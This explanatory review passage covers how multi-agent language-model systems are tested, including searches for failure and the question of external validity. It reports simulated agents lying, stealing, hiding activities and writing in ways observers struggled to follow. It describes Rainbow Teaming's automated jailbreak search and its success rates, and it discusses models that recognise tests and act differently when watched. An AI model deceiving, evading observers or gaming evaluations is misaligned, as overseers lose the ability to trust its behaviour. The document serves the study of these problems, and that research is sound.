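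### Shocks in the second experiment

In September 2026, the company announced *Emergence World 2*. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the company ran seven worlds for 16 days and disturbed them with events such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents accepted false claims without checking them and voted to remove a fellow agent. According to the company, the agents also tried to hide some of their activities and developed ways of writing that human observers struggled to follow.

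A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* ("A new disturbing simulation", 2026), adds that the agents made over 850,000 calls to their models and produced 7.86 million words. It names seven models or model families, so each world probably ran on one. If each world ran once, the experiment provides only seven observations of a collective. A world populated only by Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when they ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The Grok world in the first experiment lasted about as long, so this roughly repeats the earlier result, although the rules and model version may have changed.

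Agents in the first experiment also lied and stole, without any staged phishing attack. To find out what the shocks added, the company would need to run the same world with and without them. It could save a world just before the shock, as *BazaarBench* saved its markets, and continue it several times with the shock and several times without it.

A precedent for towns like these is Project Sid, in which the company Altera put large groups of language-model agents into the video game Minecraft in 2024. Akkil and colleagues describe agents that took on specialised roles, managed shared resources and spread cultural norms, including a religion. They report that the simulation lasted four hours, or 12 days in the game, and used models from one vendor. The project is best read as an informal demonstration that agents can behave in these ways.

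### Partners that developers have not seen

In an open market, an agent will mostly deal with agents that its developer never tested it with. Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, was an early attempt to measure how well agents cope with this. Developers train a group of agents in a simple game. Evaluators then place some of these agents among unfamiliar ones and record the average reward the developers' agents earn. The unfamiliar agents may cooperate in one scenario and exploit cooperators in another. The agents were neural networks that chose from a short list of moves, not language models that could talk.

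The Concordia contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, applied the idea to language models in 2024. The organisers scored the submitted agents in written scenarios, such as negotiations and collective-action problems, that entrants could not prepare for. The agents had trouble cooperating in unfamiliar situations, especially when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm.

Both projects usefully hide part of the test from the developer. An agent that does well with familiar partners may only have adapted to them. Its average score with hidden partners is a fairer estimate of how it will do with strangers, but only strangers like those the evaluators chose. If they chose six cooperative partners and two hostile ones, the average represents a setting where cooperative partners are three times as common as hostile ones. *Emergence World* could use the same method by having outsiders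 choose the models and roles for a final set of worlds, after the company had stated what it expected to happen.

### Possible and frequent

A single run with an accurate log is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible in that configuration. One such run can show, for example, that an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can steal from another agent. A developer who had assumed otherwise would have to change the assumption or prevent agents from taking credits without permission.

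A single run gives little information about how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour appears in that run, its true frequency could be anything from 5 to 100 per cent of runs, at the same 95 per cent confidence level used for the rule of three. The lower limit holds only if the researchers chose the behaviour before the run. Suppose a town of agents could do 1,000 strange things, each with a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a run. A run would then have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and researchers who reported whichever one they saw would be reporting a behaviour that occurs in only one in 1,000 runs.

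Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which the company calls a milestone for multi-agent research. The vote may be a regular result of the prompts and rules, or it may be an accident that 1,000 further runs would not repeat. Others could test this by repeating the simulation, because the company has published its prompts and settings. But a run takes 15 real days, so 300 in a row would take more than 12 years. Running them in parallel would be faster, but would still mean paying for every model call. A cheaper test would be to recreate the situation just before the vote and run only the next day many times. That would measure how often agents in Mira's position vote this way, but not how often a town reaches that position.

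None of the four recent testbeds has sampled more than a small part of its possible configurations.

| Testbed | Agents and length | Runs of each configuration | Mixes of models tried | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magentic Marketplace* | 132 or 400 agents, one round of shopping | 5 | Nine models, compared one at a time | Agents strongly favour the first proposal |
| Diagon, by Liu and colleagues | 25 agents, 24 rounds | 10 | 1 starting mix out of 23,751 | Visible model names sharply reduce trade between models |
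| Emergence World, by Akkil and colleagues | 10 agents, 15 days | "Several", with figures from one | 5 out of 286 | Crime and survival differ greatly between models |
| Emergence World 2, as Barkley reports it | Seven worlds, 16 days; agents per world not given | Not given | Probably one model per world | Agents accept false claims and act on them |

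## Automated search for mixes and environments that fail

A firm that tests the headphone market with random configurations will spend most of its runs on markets where nothing goes wrong. If one configuration in 100,000 always ends with shoppers paying double, a firm that draws 3,000 at random has about a 3 per cent chance of including one that does. A search does better because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next configuration. If shoppers lost more when two sellers switched to the cheap model, the firm can try switching a third.

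The simplest search starts with one configuration, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if shoppers lose more money. It relies on configurations similar to a bad one also being somewhat bad. If a failure appears in only one exact configuration and similar ones show no extra losses, this search is no more likely to find it than random guessing. It also tends to find a single failure and stay there. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example found in each of many categories, which in failure testing means the most harmful one.

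### MAP-Elites in the headphone market

Most of this work builds on MAP-Elites, a method Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis at University College London, describes the method. A score f(x) measures how good a candidate x is, and a descriptor function d(x) assigns it to a cell in a grid called the archive. For each cell z, the method looks for the x with the highest f(x) among those with d(x) = z.

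For the headphone market, the tester could choose two descriptors: how many of the ten agents run on the cheap model, and how many pairs of headphones the shops have for the six shoppers. Dividing each descriptor into three ranges gives the archive nine cells. The score is the loss to users, measured as the average amount a shopper pays above the shop's cost. The search can also change settings in the configuration that neither descriptor covers, such as the prompts and whether sellers see one another's prices.

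The tester first runs a few random configurations and puts each in its cell. Suppose there are three:

- A has two agents on the cheap model and 15 pairs in stock, and shoppers lose $3 each.
- B has five such agents and nine pairs, with a loss of $10.
- C has eight such agents and 14 pairs, with a loss of $6.

The program then repeatedly selects a configuration from the archive at random, mutates it (makes a small change), runs the result, and works out its score and cell. It adds the new configuration to the archive if the cell is empty or if the new configuration scores higher than the one already there. Otherwise, it discards the new configuration.

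| Selected | Mutation | Cell of the new configuration | Loss per shopper | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Cut the stock from 9 pairs to 5 | 4–6 cheap agents, 6 pairs or fewer | $22 | Cell was empty, so keep it as D |
| D | Move two more agents to the cheap model | 7–10 cheap agents, 6 pairs or fewer | $64 | Cell was empty, so keep it as E |
| A | Let sellers see one another's prices | 0–3 cheap agents, 12 pairs or more | $8 | Replaces A, which scored $3 |
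| C | Reword the sellers' prompts | 7–10 cheap agents, 12 pairs or more | $4 | Discard it, because C scored $6 |

E is a serious failure that descends from two fairly harmless markets. Researchers call such ancestors stepping stones, and the archive keeps them even when worse configurations exist elsewhere. After a few thousand iterations, it might look like this:

| Agents on the cheap model | 12 pairs or more | 7–11 pairs | 6 pairs or fewer |
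|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | $9 | $13 | $24 |
| 4–6 | $11 | $16 | $31 |
| 7–10 | $14 | $71 | $78 |

The archive suggests that large losses come from having many agents on the cheap model. Even with 7–11 pairs in stock, which is enough for everyone, the worst loss jumps from $16 to $71 once seven or more agents run on that model. A search for only the single worst market would have returned the one with a $78 loss, where pairs were scarce, and the tester might have blamed the shortage.

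Chance can inflate these figures because the program keeps the highest scores. Suppose 100 configurations in one cell all have a true average loss of $10, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of $10. If the losses follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 scores will be about $35 on average. Scoring each configuration by the mean of four runs would lower that to about $23, still more than double the true average. The tester should therefore rerun every configuration in the final archive with new random draws before reporting its loss. At one run a minute, 2,000 iterations with four runs each take about five and a half days.

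### Prompts that break a single model

Researchers have mostly used quality-diversity search to attack single language models. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds an archive of harmful prompts, arranged in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. At each step, the program picks a prompt from the archive and a target cell, favouring cells where it has had little success. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the model under attack answers the new prompt. Another language model judges whether this answer or the answer to the prompt already in the cell is less safe, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the less safe answer.

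After 2,000 iterations, about 92 of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98 did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A version that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch did worse, which is evidence that building on earlier prompts helps. Training a model on the prompts made it more resistant to later attacks. Because the program had spent 2,000 iterations improving the prompts, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user gets an unsafe answer.

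A search that runs for thousands of steps will also find its judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rates a harmless answer as dangerous, the prompt that produced it takes its cell and may stay there. Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare pairs of answers because language models agree with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. They also measured success with two classifiers that were not used to choose which prompts to keep. The classifiers agreed with human raters 81 and 78 per cent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time.

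Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train a set of attacking models, each specialised in part of the grid, instead of evolving individual prompts as Rainbow Teaming did. They report about 28 per cent more coverage of the grid than earlier ways of training attackers, and a 26 per cent higher total score across its cells. They also criticise methods that measure variety by wording, because two prompts can share few words and still use the same trick. The same problem would arise with collectives, because two logs with different messages may record the same rise in prices.

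Automated search has also moved from prompts to agents that use tools. *ProbeAgent* (2026) covers 347 generated environments and 1,244 failures, condensed into 536 descriptions. One describes an agent that should produce a file but keeps researching until the run ends. The agents appear to have worked alone. Related agents, such as two versions of one model, shared more kinds of failure than unrelated ones, which fits Reid and colleagues' warning about monoculture.

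### Situations that beat a whole team

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a version of MAP-Elites for groups of agents, which Samvelyan's thesis describes in full. The paper used MADRID to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football. Copies of one neural network control TiZero's ten outfield players. TiZero trained for 45 days, and its developers claimed it had mastered the game.

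Each candidate in the search is a set of starting positions for the 20 outfield players and the ball, and a mutation shifts these positions slightly at random. The archive has 8,160 cells, one for each combination of comparison team and patch of the pitch where the ball starts. There are 160 patches and 51 comparison teams, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots.

The score is regret, which measures how much better a comparison team R does than the target T from the same position:

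Regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

V(R, T) is 1 if R scores against T, −1 if T scores, and 0 if neither does within a short period of play. V(T, T) is the same quantity when TiZero also plays R's side. If a weak bot scores from a position where TiZero can't, the regret is 1. The program averages four repetitions because the simulated game is partly random.

On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is the better team. After the search, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90 per cent of the positions in the archive. Samvelyan found TiZero passing to players who were clearly offside and shooting into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents, and in one example three of them failed to stop an attacker moving slowly with the ball.

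Regret would be a better score for the headphone market than the plain loss in the toy example. With five pairs for six shoppers, prices are likely to rise even if every agent behaves well, so part of the loss in the scarce column is unavoidable. To calculate regret, the tester could run the same market with simple, honest trading programs in place of the agents, and subtract that loss from the agents' loss. But regret reveals only failures that don't also occur in the comparison. If the replacement sellers also stop cutting their prices, regret can be zero even though prices climb.

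MADRID varies the situation a team faces but keeps the make-up of the team fixed. MAESTRO, another method in the thesis, comes closer to searching over mixes. It trains agents for two-player laser tag and car racing by looking for difficult pairs of opponent and environment, and it keeps a separate store of hard environments for each opponent. In the examples that Samvelyan plots, the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average did not make the hardest pair. A tester who first looks for the worst mix of agents, and then for the worst environment for that mix, can miss the worst combination in the same way.

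### Mixes of language-model agents

Little or no published work seems to search over mixes of language-model agents for ones that fail. FLARE, a fuzzing tool by Hui and colleagues, comes fairly close because one of its mutations switches an agent to another model. But coverage guides its search, so it does not favor changes that make a mix more harmful.

More often, researchers run a few chosen teams and classify what went wrong. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such studies often describe failures precisely but don't connect them to specific configurations. An archive would make that connection by storing every failure with the configuration that produced it.

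One reason for the gap is probably the compute and time that each run takes. An attempt in Rainbow Teaming takes a handful of model calls, whereas a run of a collective can take thousands. A search with 2,000 iterations is feasible for a market that finishes in a minute, but not for a town like *Emergence World*, where each run lasts 15 days.

When a response function predicts the group well, the tester could search with the mean-field equation and run full simulations only on the cells it predicts to be worst. The search would exploit errors in the equation, just as it exploits a judge's mistakes, so some of those cells would turn out to be harmless. The full simulations would easily reveal these false alarms, but not failures in cells that the equation wrongly rates as safe, since those cells would not be simulated.

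### More failures or more ground

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, compared a method designed to spread tests widely with one that targeted likely failures. Their tool, AIProbe, uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every setting into equal slices and draws a value from each. Ten tests of a market with ten possible stock levels would include every level once. For comparison, they described each agent to GPT-4o and asked it for 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail.

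In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, GPT-4o's configurations produced 4,890 failures and AIProbe's produced 483, but AIProbe reached about 80 times as many of the possible states. In the game Flappy Bird, GPT-4o's configurations produced 7,885 failures and covered 62 per cent of the states, while AIProbe's produced 1,238 and covered 99.9 per cent. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the agents are sound in most situations and weak in a few, and that a well-informed guesser can target those few.

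The aircraft result is the stronger of the two, because elsewhere the paper gives AIProbe's totals as 54 for the aircraft and 7,992 for Flappy Bird. With those figures, GPT-4o's lead grows for the aircraft and disappears for Flappy Bird. In the only setting with several agents, where three had to reach three landmarks without colliding, the two methods found almost the same number of failures (137 and 139) and had equal coverage. Aiming for failures therefore doesn't always reduce coverage, but it easily can, because runs in a region already known to produce failures don't explore other regions.

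Raw failure counts can mislead in other ways. An older search tool found 268 failures in the aircraft simulation, but only 17 were distinct. Some failures also have nothing to do with the agent. AIProbe gives each task to a separate planning program and counts a failure against the agent only if the planner can solve the task. In a maze with lava tiles, the standard agent failed about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, all of which the planner had found impossible.

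MAP-Elites is a compromise between the two aims. The tester has to choose the grid's axes, and the archive then rewards the program for reaching every part of the grid while it looks for the worst case in each cell. But all nine cells in the headphone example can be full after a few dozen runs, even though the program has tried only a tiny share of the configurations inside them.

### The likeliest path to a failure

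The most harmful market in an archive may need a chain of events that will never happen. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks for the most probable path to a failure. The tester lists the random events that can occur at each step of a run and gives each a probability. If the events are independent, the probability of a path is the product of its events' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

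log P(path) = log p(event 1) + log p(event 2) + … + log p(event T)

A learning program chooses the events to make this sum as high as possible. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, but the penalty is smaller the closer the run came to one. This steers the program first towards failures, then towards ordinary ways of reaching them.

Suppose the headphone market can fail after a false rumour (probability 0.001) combined with a late delivery (0.05), or after three slow price updates in a row (0.1 each). The rumour and late delivery have a combined probability of 0.00005, and the three slow updates are 20 times more likely, at 0.001. An engineer with time to fix only one should probably fix the price updates.

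If the probabilities of the events are right, the probability of the most likely path to failure is a lower limit on the failure rate, but the true rate can be much higher. For example, if that path has a probability of 0.1 per cent and 10,000 other paths to failure each have a probability of one in a million, the other paths together add 1 per cent. The agents' own choices are also random, and a tester usually has no probabilities for the messages they might write. A practical version would search over outside events, such as delays and shortages, and run each sequence many times to measure how often the agents fail.

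### Strong players that lose to weak ones

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained opponents against it, and Samvelyan reports that these won over 97 per cent of their games. The opponents were poor players whom amateurs could beat easily, but they had learned to trick KataGo into serious blunders. Millions of games against ordinary strong play had not revealed the weakness, because strong players don't normally make the moves that expose it.

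In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to defend Go programs: training them on the known attacks, training them against a series of new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program.

For an agent market, the result suggests that tests with typical partners can miss serious failures. A shopper agent could get good prices from a thousand normal sellers and still hand over its whole budget to an unusual one that would go bankrupt in honest trade. Go is an easy case for a search in some respects, since the rules are fixed and the winner is always clear. The attackers could also play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but a fraudster who can open accounts with a popular shopping agent may be able to do something similar. A developer who fixes a failure should also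 run a new search, because replaying the archive of old attacks shows only whether those attacks still work.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can miss a failure because its descriptors leave out what matters. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, generated 90 test scenarios for an airline's customer-service agent from its written policy, then introduced seven defects. One defect removed the rule on cancelling within 24 hours, which none of the scenarios covered, so the archive had no cell in which the damage could appear. This was a small pilot with one agent, and most scenarios ran once for each defect, but the difficulty is general. If the tester of the headphone market uses only the mix and the stock as axes, nothing pushes the program to explore how often sellers update their prices.

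Yadav suggests adding descriptors that depend on what happens in a run, such as whether the agent passes the customer to a human. In the headphone market, one such descriptor could be the number of price cuts that rivals match. He also argues for reading an archive cell by cell. When he removed the agent's cancellation tool, the agent failed all three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and that it had previously passed. Yet the number of passes among all 50 tasks rose from 25 to 27, because results on other tasks changed.

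Results also depend on the search budget. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, searched for attacks on four models, using an archive of 216 cells and up to 30 generations of 30 candidates each. The search never got a compliant answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly every candidate got the same middling score for an ambiguous reply, so the search had no better candidates to build on. Mitra declines to conclude that the model is safe and says that a larger search might succeed. Only 36 of the 216 cells were filled. Even a candidate that the model refuses outright can fill an empty cell, so the search never tried the kinds of attack that the other 180 cells represent.

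An unreliable oracle can also make a search appear to find no failures. Mitra's oracle was a program that looked for phrases typical of refusals, and a check of 50 responses suggested that it misclassified about 12 per cent. An oracle that missed price climbs would score them all zero, so the search would not record any.

Testers can plant faults to check a search, just as they can to check a coverage measure. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults within 2,000 iterations, an empty archive is fair evidence that no similar failures remain.

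### Getting a failure rate back

A search that finds 500 failures in 2,000 runs has not found a failure rate of 25 per cent, because it chose its runs in order to fail. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply to a search that finds none. The usual reply is that the tester can correct for the choice if two things are known: the probability p(x) of each configuration in deployment, and the probability q(x) with which the tester drew it. The estimate is then

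Failure rate = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose a tester has found by searching that markets with scarce stock and seven or more agents on the cheap model are dangerous, and knows from company records that 1 per cent of deployed markets are like this. The tester makes 1,000 new runs, half of them in such markets. Of those 500 runs, 100 fail, and none of the others do. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2 per cent. With ordinary random sampling, about ten runs would have been in the dangerous markets and perhaps two would have failed, too few for a precise estimate.

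The correction is mathematically sound, but searching makes the estimate more precise only in the regions it has found. After 500 runs without a failure in the other 99 per cent of markets, their failure rate could still be 0.6 per cent, three times the estimated total rate.

Applying the formula directly to the runs of a search is also difficult. In MAP-Elites, the chance of testing a configuration depends on everything already in the archive, and it is hard to calculate when a language model writes the mutations. If q(x) is zero for some configurations that fail in deployment, no weighting can account for them. It is safer to use the search only to locate dangerous regions and then, as in the example, draw new runs at fixed rates. Those runs should be typical of each region in deployment rather than taken from the archive, which holds the worst case in each cell.

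In an open market, the tester has to guess p(x), the share of deployed markets of each kind, and the result depends heavily on that guess. With the same one-in-five failure rate inside the dangerous region, the region adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate if it makes up 1 per cent of deployed markets, and 4 points if it makes up 20 per cent. The tester can still publish the failure rate for each region and let every marketplace apply its own proportions. Against an attacker, the worst cell in the archive is a better guide to the risk than any average.

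## How far simulated results predict deployed behaviour

A price climb in a simulated headphone market is a warning about real markets only if whatever caused the climb is also present in those markets. Which features have to match depends on what the tester is simulating. Some researchers use language-model agents as stand-ins for people, for example to explore how voters might react to a policy. Others simulate agents that will be deployed, and can put those same agents in the testbed. Much of the published criticism of agent simulations is about stand-ins for people, and only part of it applies to tests of agents that will be deployed.

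### Stand-ins for people and agents that play themselves

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that convincing role-play does not make an agent a faithful model of a person. If a researcher simulates how nurses would respond to a new pay scheme, an agent may sound like a nurse but decide by rules that no nurse follows, because different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. The agent also tends to fill gaps in a short role description with stereotypes, and a small change in wording can alter its choices. Training it on real people's writing may make it better at describing a nurse's motives without making it act on them when the pay changes.

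A seller agent in the headphone market is itself the system being tested, not a stand-in for another seller. If its model prices headphones like a caricature of a shopkeeper, the deployed seller will do the same, so the test has recorded its behaviour accurately.

Li and Tao's other main argument, which applies to both kinds of simulation, is that group outcomes often depend as much on the environment as on the agents. The environment includes who sees what, who may act when, how actions change the world, and what everyone knows at the start. Testbeds often leave these choices implicit in prompts and code. For example, a testbed may let agents act one after another, while deployed sellers act at the same time. In a market like *Magentic Marketplace*, where agents strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, the order of turns could decide who makes the sale. A tester who writes a product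 recall into every prompt has also assumed that all ten agents notice it at once, when perhaps only two would in the deployed market.

Li and Tao want testers to specify each of these mechanisms separately, log it, and change one at a time. If a spending limit prevents price climbs only when sellers take turns in alphabetical order, the tester has learned much more about the turn order than about the limit. Some researchers object that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older simulations. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling, where they are harder to check. This reply is especially strong for marketplaces, which already have written rules and software that enforces them.

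| Possible mismatch | Agents standing in for people | Agents that will be deployed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's habits, such as agreeing too readily | An error | Real behaviour, if the deployed agent has the same model, prompt and tools |
| Who sees what, and when | An error | An error |
| The other participants | They must resemble people | Exact if one firm runs them all, otherwise partly guesses |
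| History | A lifetime of experience that no prompt conveys | Memories and habits that build up after release |

Most agent markets will also include the agents' human owners, who give instructions, complain about bad purchases and switch their agents off. A tester who simulates those owners with a language model also faces the problems in the middle column.

### From one model's habits to a whole population

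*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies that put language models inside simulated societies. The micro-to-macro validity gap arises when a model's flaws affect its agents' behaviour and spread through their interactions, until the group does something that looks plausible but has no sound causal basis. Suppose training has made a model overly agreeable. An agent on that model agrees with its neighbours, each neighbour stores the agreement as support for its view, and the simulated town reaches a consensus that a real town would not.

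A flaw in individual agents can have a disproportionately large or small effect on the group. To measure this, Taillandier and colleagues propose corrupting a small fraction ε of the agents' memories and recording how far the group's outcome shifts. If the shift is proportional to ε^α, doubling the corruption doubles the shift when α is 1 and quadruples it when α is 2. They would separately measure whether the shift keeps growing over time.

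Agents may also drift back to the model's default behaviour, whatever roles they started with. This is harder to notice because nothing becomes unstable. Taillandier and colleagues suggest tracking it with an index of how much the agents have converged by time t:

DHI(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) / Var(X₀)

Var(Xₜ) is the variance of the agents' positions on some scale at time t, and Var(X₀) is the initial variance. Suppose the six headphone shoppers begin with different maximum prices, and the variance of those prices falls from 400 to 40 after a week, giving an index of 0.9. If the shoppers stand in for people, the tester should suspect that the model's default has replaced their personalities. If they are the agents that customers will use, the result is a finding about the product, because deployed shoppers may converge in the same way. Sellers could then learn to charge exactly what they will all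 pay.

Another of their proposals works equally well for both kinds of simulation. The tester replaces the agents with simple programs that ignore one another but make each choice as often as the agents did. If prices climb just as often, the interaction between agents did not cause the climb in that setting, and tests of single agents might have revealed it. Taillandier and colleagues have proposed all these measures but have not yet estimated them in an experiment.

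They also warn of a "Fluency Fallacy", in which evaluators accept a poor decision because the agent explains it well. They suggest hiding the agents' explanations and having evaluators judge the recorded prices, payments and stock levels. This is sensible for any agent market, since a seller can give a reasonable explanation for not cutting its price.

They consider simulated people useful for training games and for exploring hypotheses, but think current methods are not good enough for precise forecasts, such as predicting an election result. Some of their reasons do not apply to a firm that simulates its own agents, but the firm still has to model the environment accurately.

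### What a testbed leaves out

For collectives of deployable agents, the most practical account of external validity comes from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute. They list five simplifications that make testing feasible:

- testing copies of one agent in isolation, which can hide weaknesses that a whole group shares
- offering fewer tools than the deployed agent will have, which hides poor choices about when to use them
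- using stylised games in place of real tasks
- stopping before the agents have adapted to one another
- feeding the agents tidy, structured information

They warn that the resulting blind spots compound. For example, if each of the five simplifications independently hid a fifth of the failures that would occur in deployment, the simulation would show 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of them. If each hid half, it would show about 3 per cent. Simplifications can also cause failures that would not occur in deployment, for instance when a crude simulated payment system makes honest agents default.

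Reid and colleagues point out that making a simulation more realistic also makes it harder to calibrate. A market with two settings, such as stock and number of sellers, is easy to match to a particular website. One with simulated fashions, delivery firms, product reviews and customer moods may resemble online shopping in general but match no actual site, because nobody has the data to set its hundreds of parameters.

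### How large a safety factor should be

As compensation, Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor. If a proportion p of simulated runs fail, the tester multiplies it by a number n and expects a deployed failure rate of

p × n

They would use a small n for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger n for a complex model of the real world.

Suppose prices climb in six of 300 simulated headphone markets, so p is 2 per cent. If the tester chooses a factor of 5, the estimate for deployment is 10 per cent. An owner who plans to open 1,000 markets should then prepare for prices to climb in about 100 of them instead of 20.

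The formula can mislead when p is zero or high. If no run fails, p is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the upper bound from the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, that bound is 1 per cent, and a factor of 5 raises it to 5 per cent. If 30 per cent of runs fail, the same factor gives an impossible 150 per cent. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this, because odds of 3 to 7 become 15 to 7, which is a rate of 68 per cent. No factor can account for a failure that the testbed cannot produce, such as fraud by a type of seller it doesn't include.

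The tester also has to justify the factor of 5. Deriving it from the simplifications is unlikely to work, because a tester will rarely know what share of the failures each one hides. In the illustration above, the right factor is about 3 if each simplification hides a fifth of the failures and 32 if each hides half.

A track record would be a better basis. Suppose a firm has opened ten earlier markets and knows the simulated and deployed failure rates for each. In the worst of these markets, the deployed rate was five times the simulated one. If the new market is a random draw from the same population, there is a one in 11 chance that its deployed rate will be more than five times its simulated rate. With 19 earlier markets, the chance of exceeding the highest earlier ratio falls to one in 20. This calculation assumes that the new market resembles the old ones, which is the same weakness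 Littlewood and Strigini found in arguments from a developer's past successes.

A safety factor matters less once a pilot has produced some data. If 30 real markets open and none has a price climb, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of price climbs in deployment is about 10 per cent, however well or badly the simulation matches reality. The factor is therefore most useful for deciding whether a pilot would be too dangerous to start.

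### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo has documented this pattern across several generations of models.

A tester can measure how often agents recognise a test by showing a model the log of a run and asking whether it was a test, though the question itself may create the suspicion. A tester can also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks artificial. Agents may recognise a test without saying so in writing, but researchers with access to the weights may find signs of this in the model's internal activity. A more direct method is to run the same market with and without an obvious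 clue, such as a shop called "Test Shop 1", and compare what the agents do. This measures only the effect of that clue. A result from any of these methods applies to one model in one testbed, so a tester can't assume it holds in a different market.

In a collective, evaluation awareness can change every agent's behaviour in the same way at once. Suppose the headphone sellers suspect a test in 75 per cent of simulated runs, and in those runs they compete hard on price and prices never climb. In the other 25 per cent, they believe the market is real, and prices climb in 4 per cent of those runs. The tester measures a rate of 1 per cent, while the deployed rate is 4 per cent, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the deployed rate.

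Ten agents that run on the same model and see the same clue will tend to become suspicious together. If they run on different models, one may notice what the others miss. If each agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing, at least one will notice in 65 per cent of runs, and it can then alert the rest with a single message.

Testers can't assume that agents will always behave worse when deployed than in simulation. An agent that takes a simulated town for a game may steal or set fire to things because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

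Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because evaluations are getting harder to conceal as models improve. They argue that awareness of being tested mainly threatens tests of alignment, because a model may behave strategically when it knows it is being watched. In a test of capability, an agent that completes the task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. By the same reasoning, awareness does little to weaken evidence that a collective can coordinate on high prices, but it undermines estimates of how often a deployed collective will do so.

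More realistic tests may reduce the problem. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third joint exercise by an international network of government AI testing bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. The participants concluded that realistic tasks and tools reduce tool errors and may make models less likely to realise that they are in a simulation. They did not measure the size of the second effect, so this conclusion is practical advice from experienced testers rather than an experimental result.

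The exercise tested agents individually, but other results are also relevant to collectives. The two models' highest safety pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent. In an earlier exercise that used conversations, pass rates had reached about 99 per cent. The models, topics and amounts of data differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the view that good behaviour in conversation poorly predicts good behaviour with tools. In a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Some apparent agent failures may therefore be caused by the testbed and would not recur in deployment.

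The method of judging test results also introduces error. The language models that judged the fraud and leakage tests disagreed with human annotators about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, respectively, and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. A tester who relies on a language model to identify failures in simulation and on customer complaints to identify them in deployment could find different failure rates even if the agents behaved identically.

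### The same market with and without real goods

Researchers could measure external validity directly by running the same collective in simulation and in deployment and comparing the results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then haggled on their behalf in four parallel markets on Slack, without human intervention. Only one market was real, meaning that people later exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it.

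In the real market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Another market had the same set-up, but people did not exchange any goods. In the other two markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

The two Opus markets differed only after trading had finished, so comparing them doesn't measure the gap between simulation and deployment. The agents had the same owners, goods and instructions in both, and the participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey. Even a perfect match between the two would show only that the result is repeatable. To measure the gap, researchers would have needed to give the market that wasn't real the usual features of a testbed, such as invented customers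 and goods.

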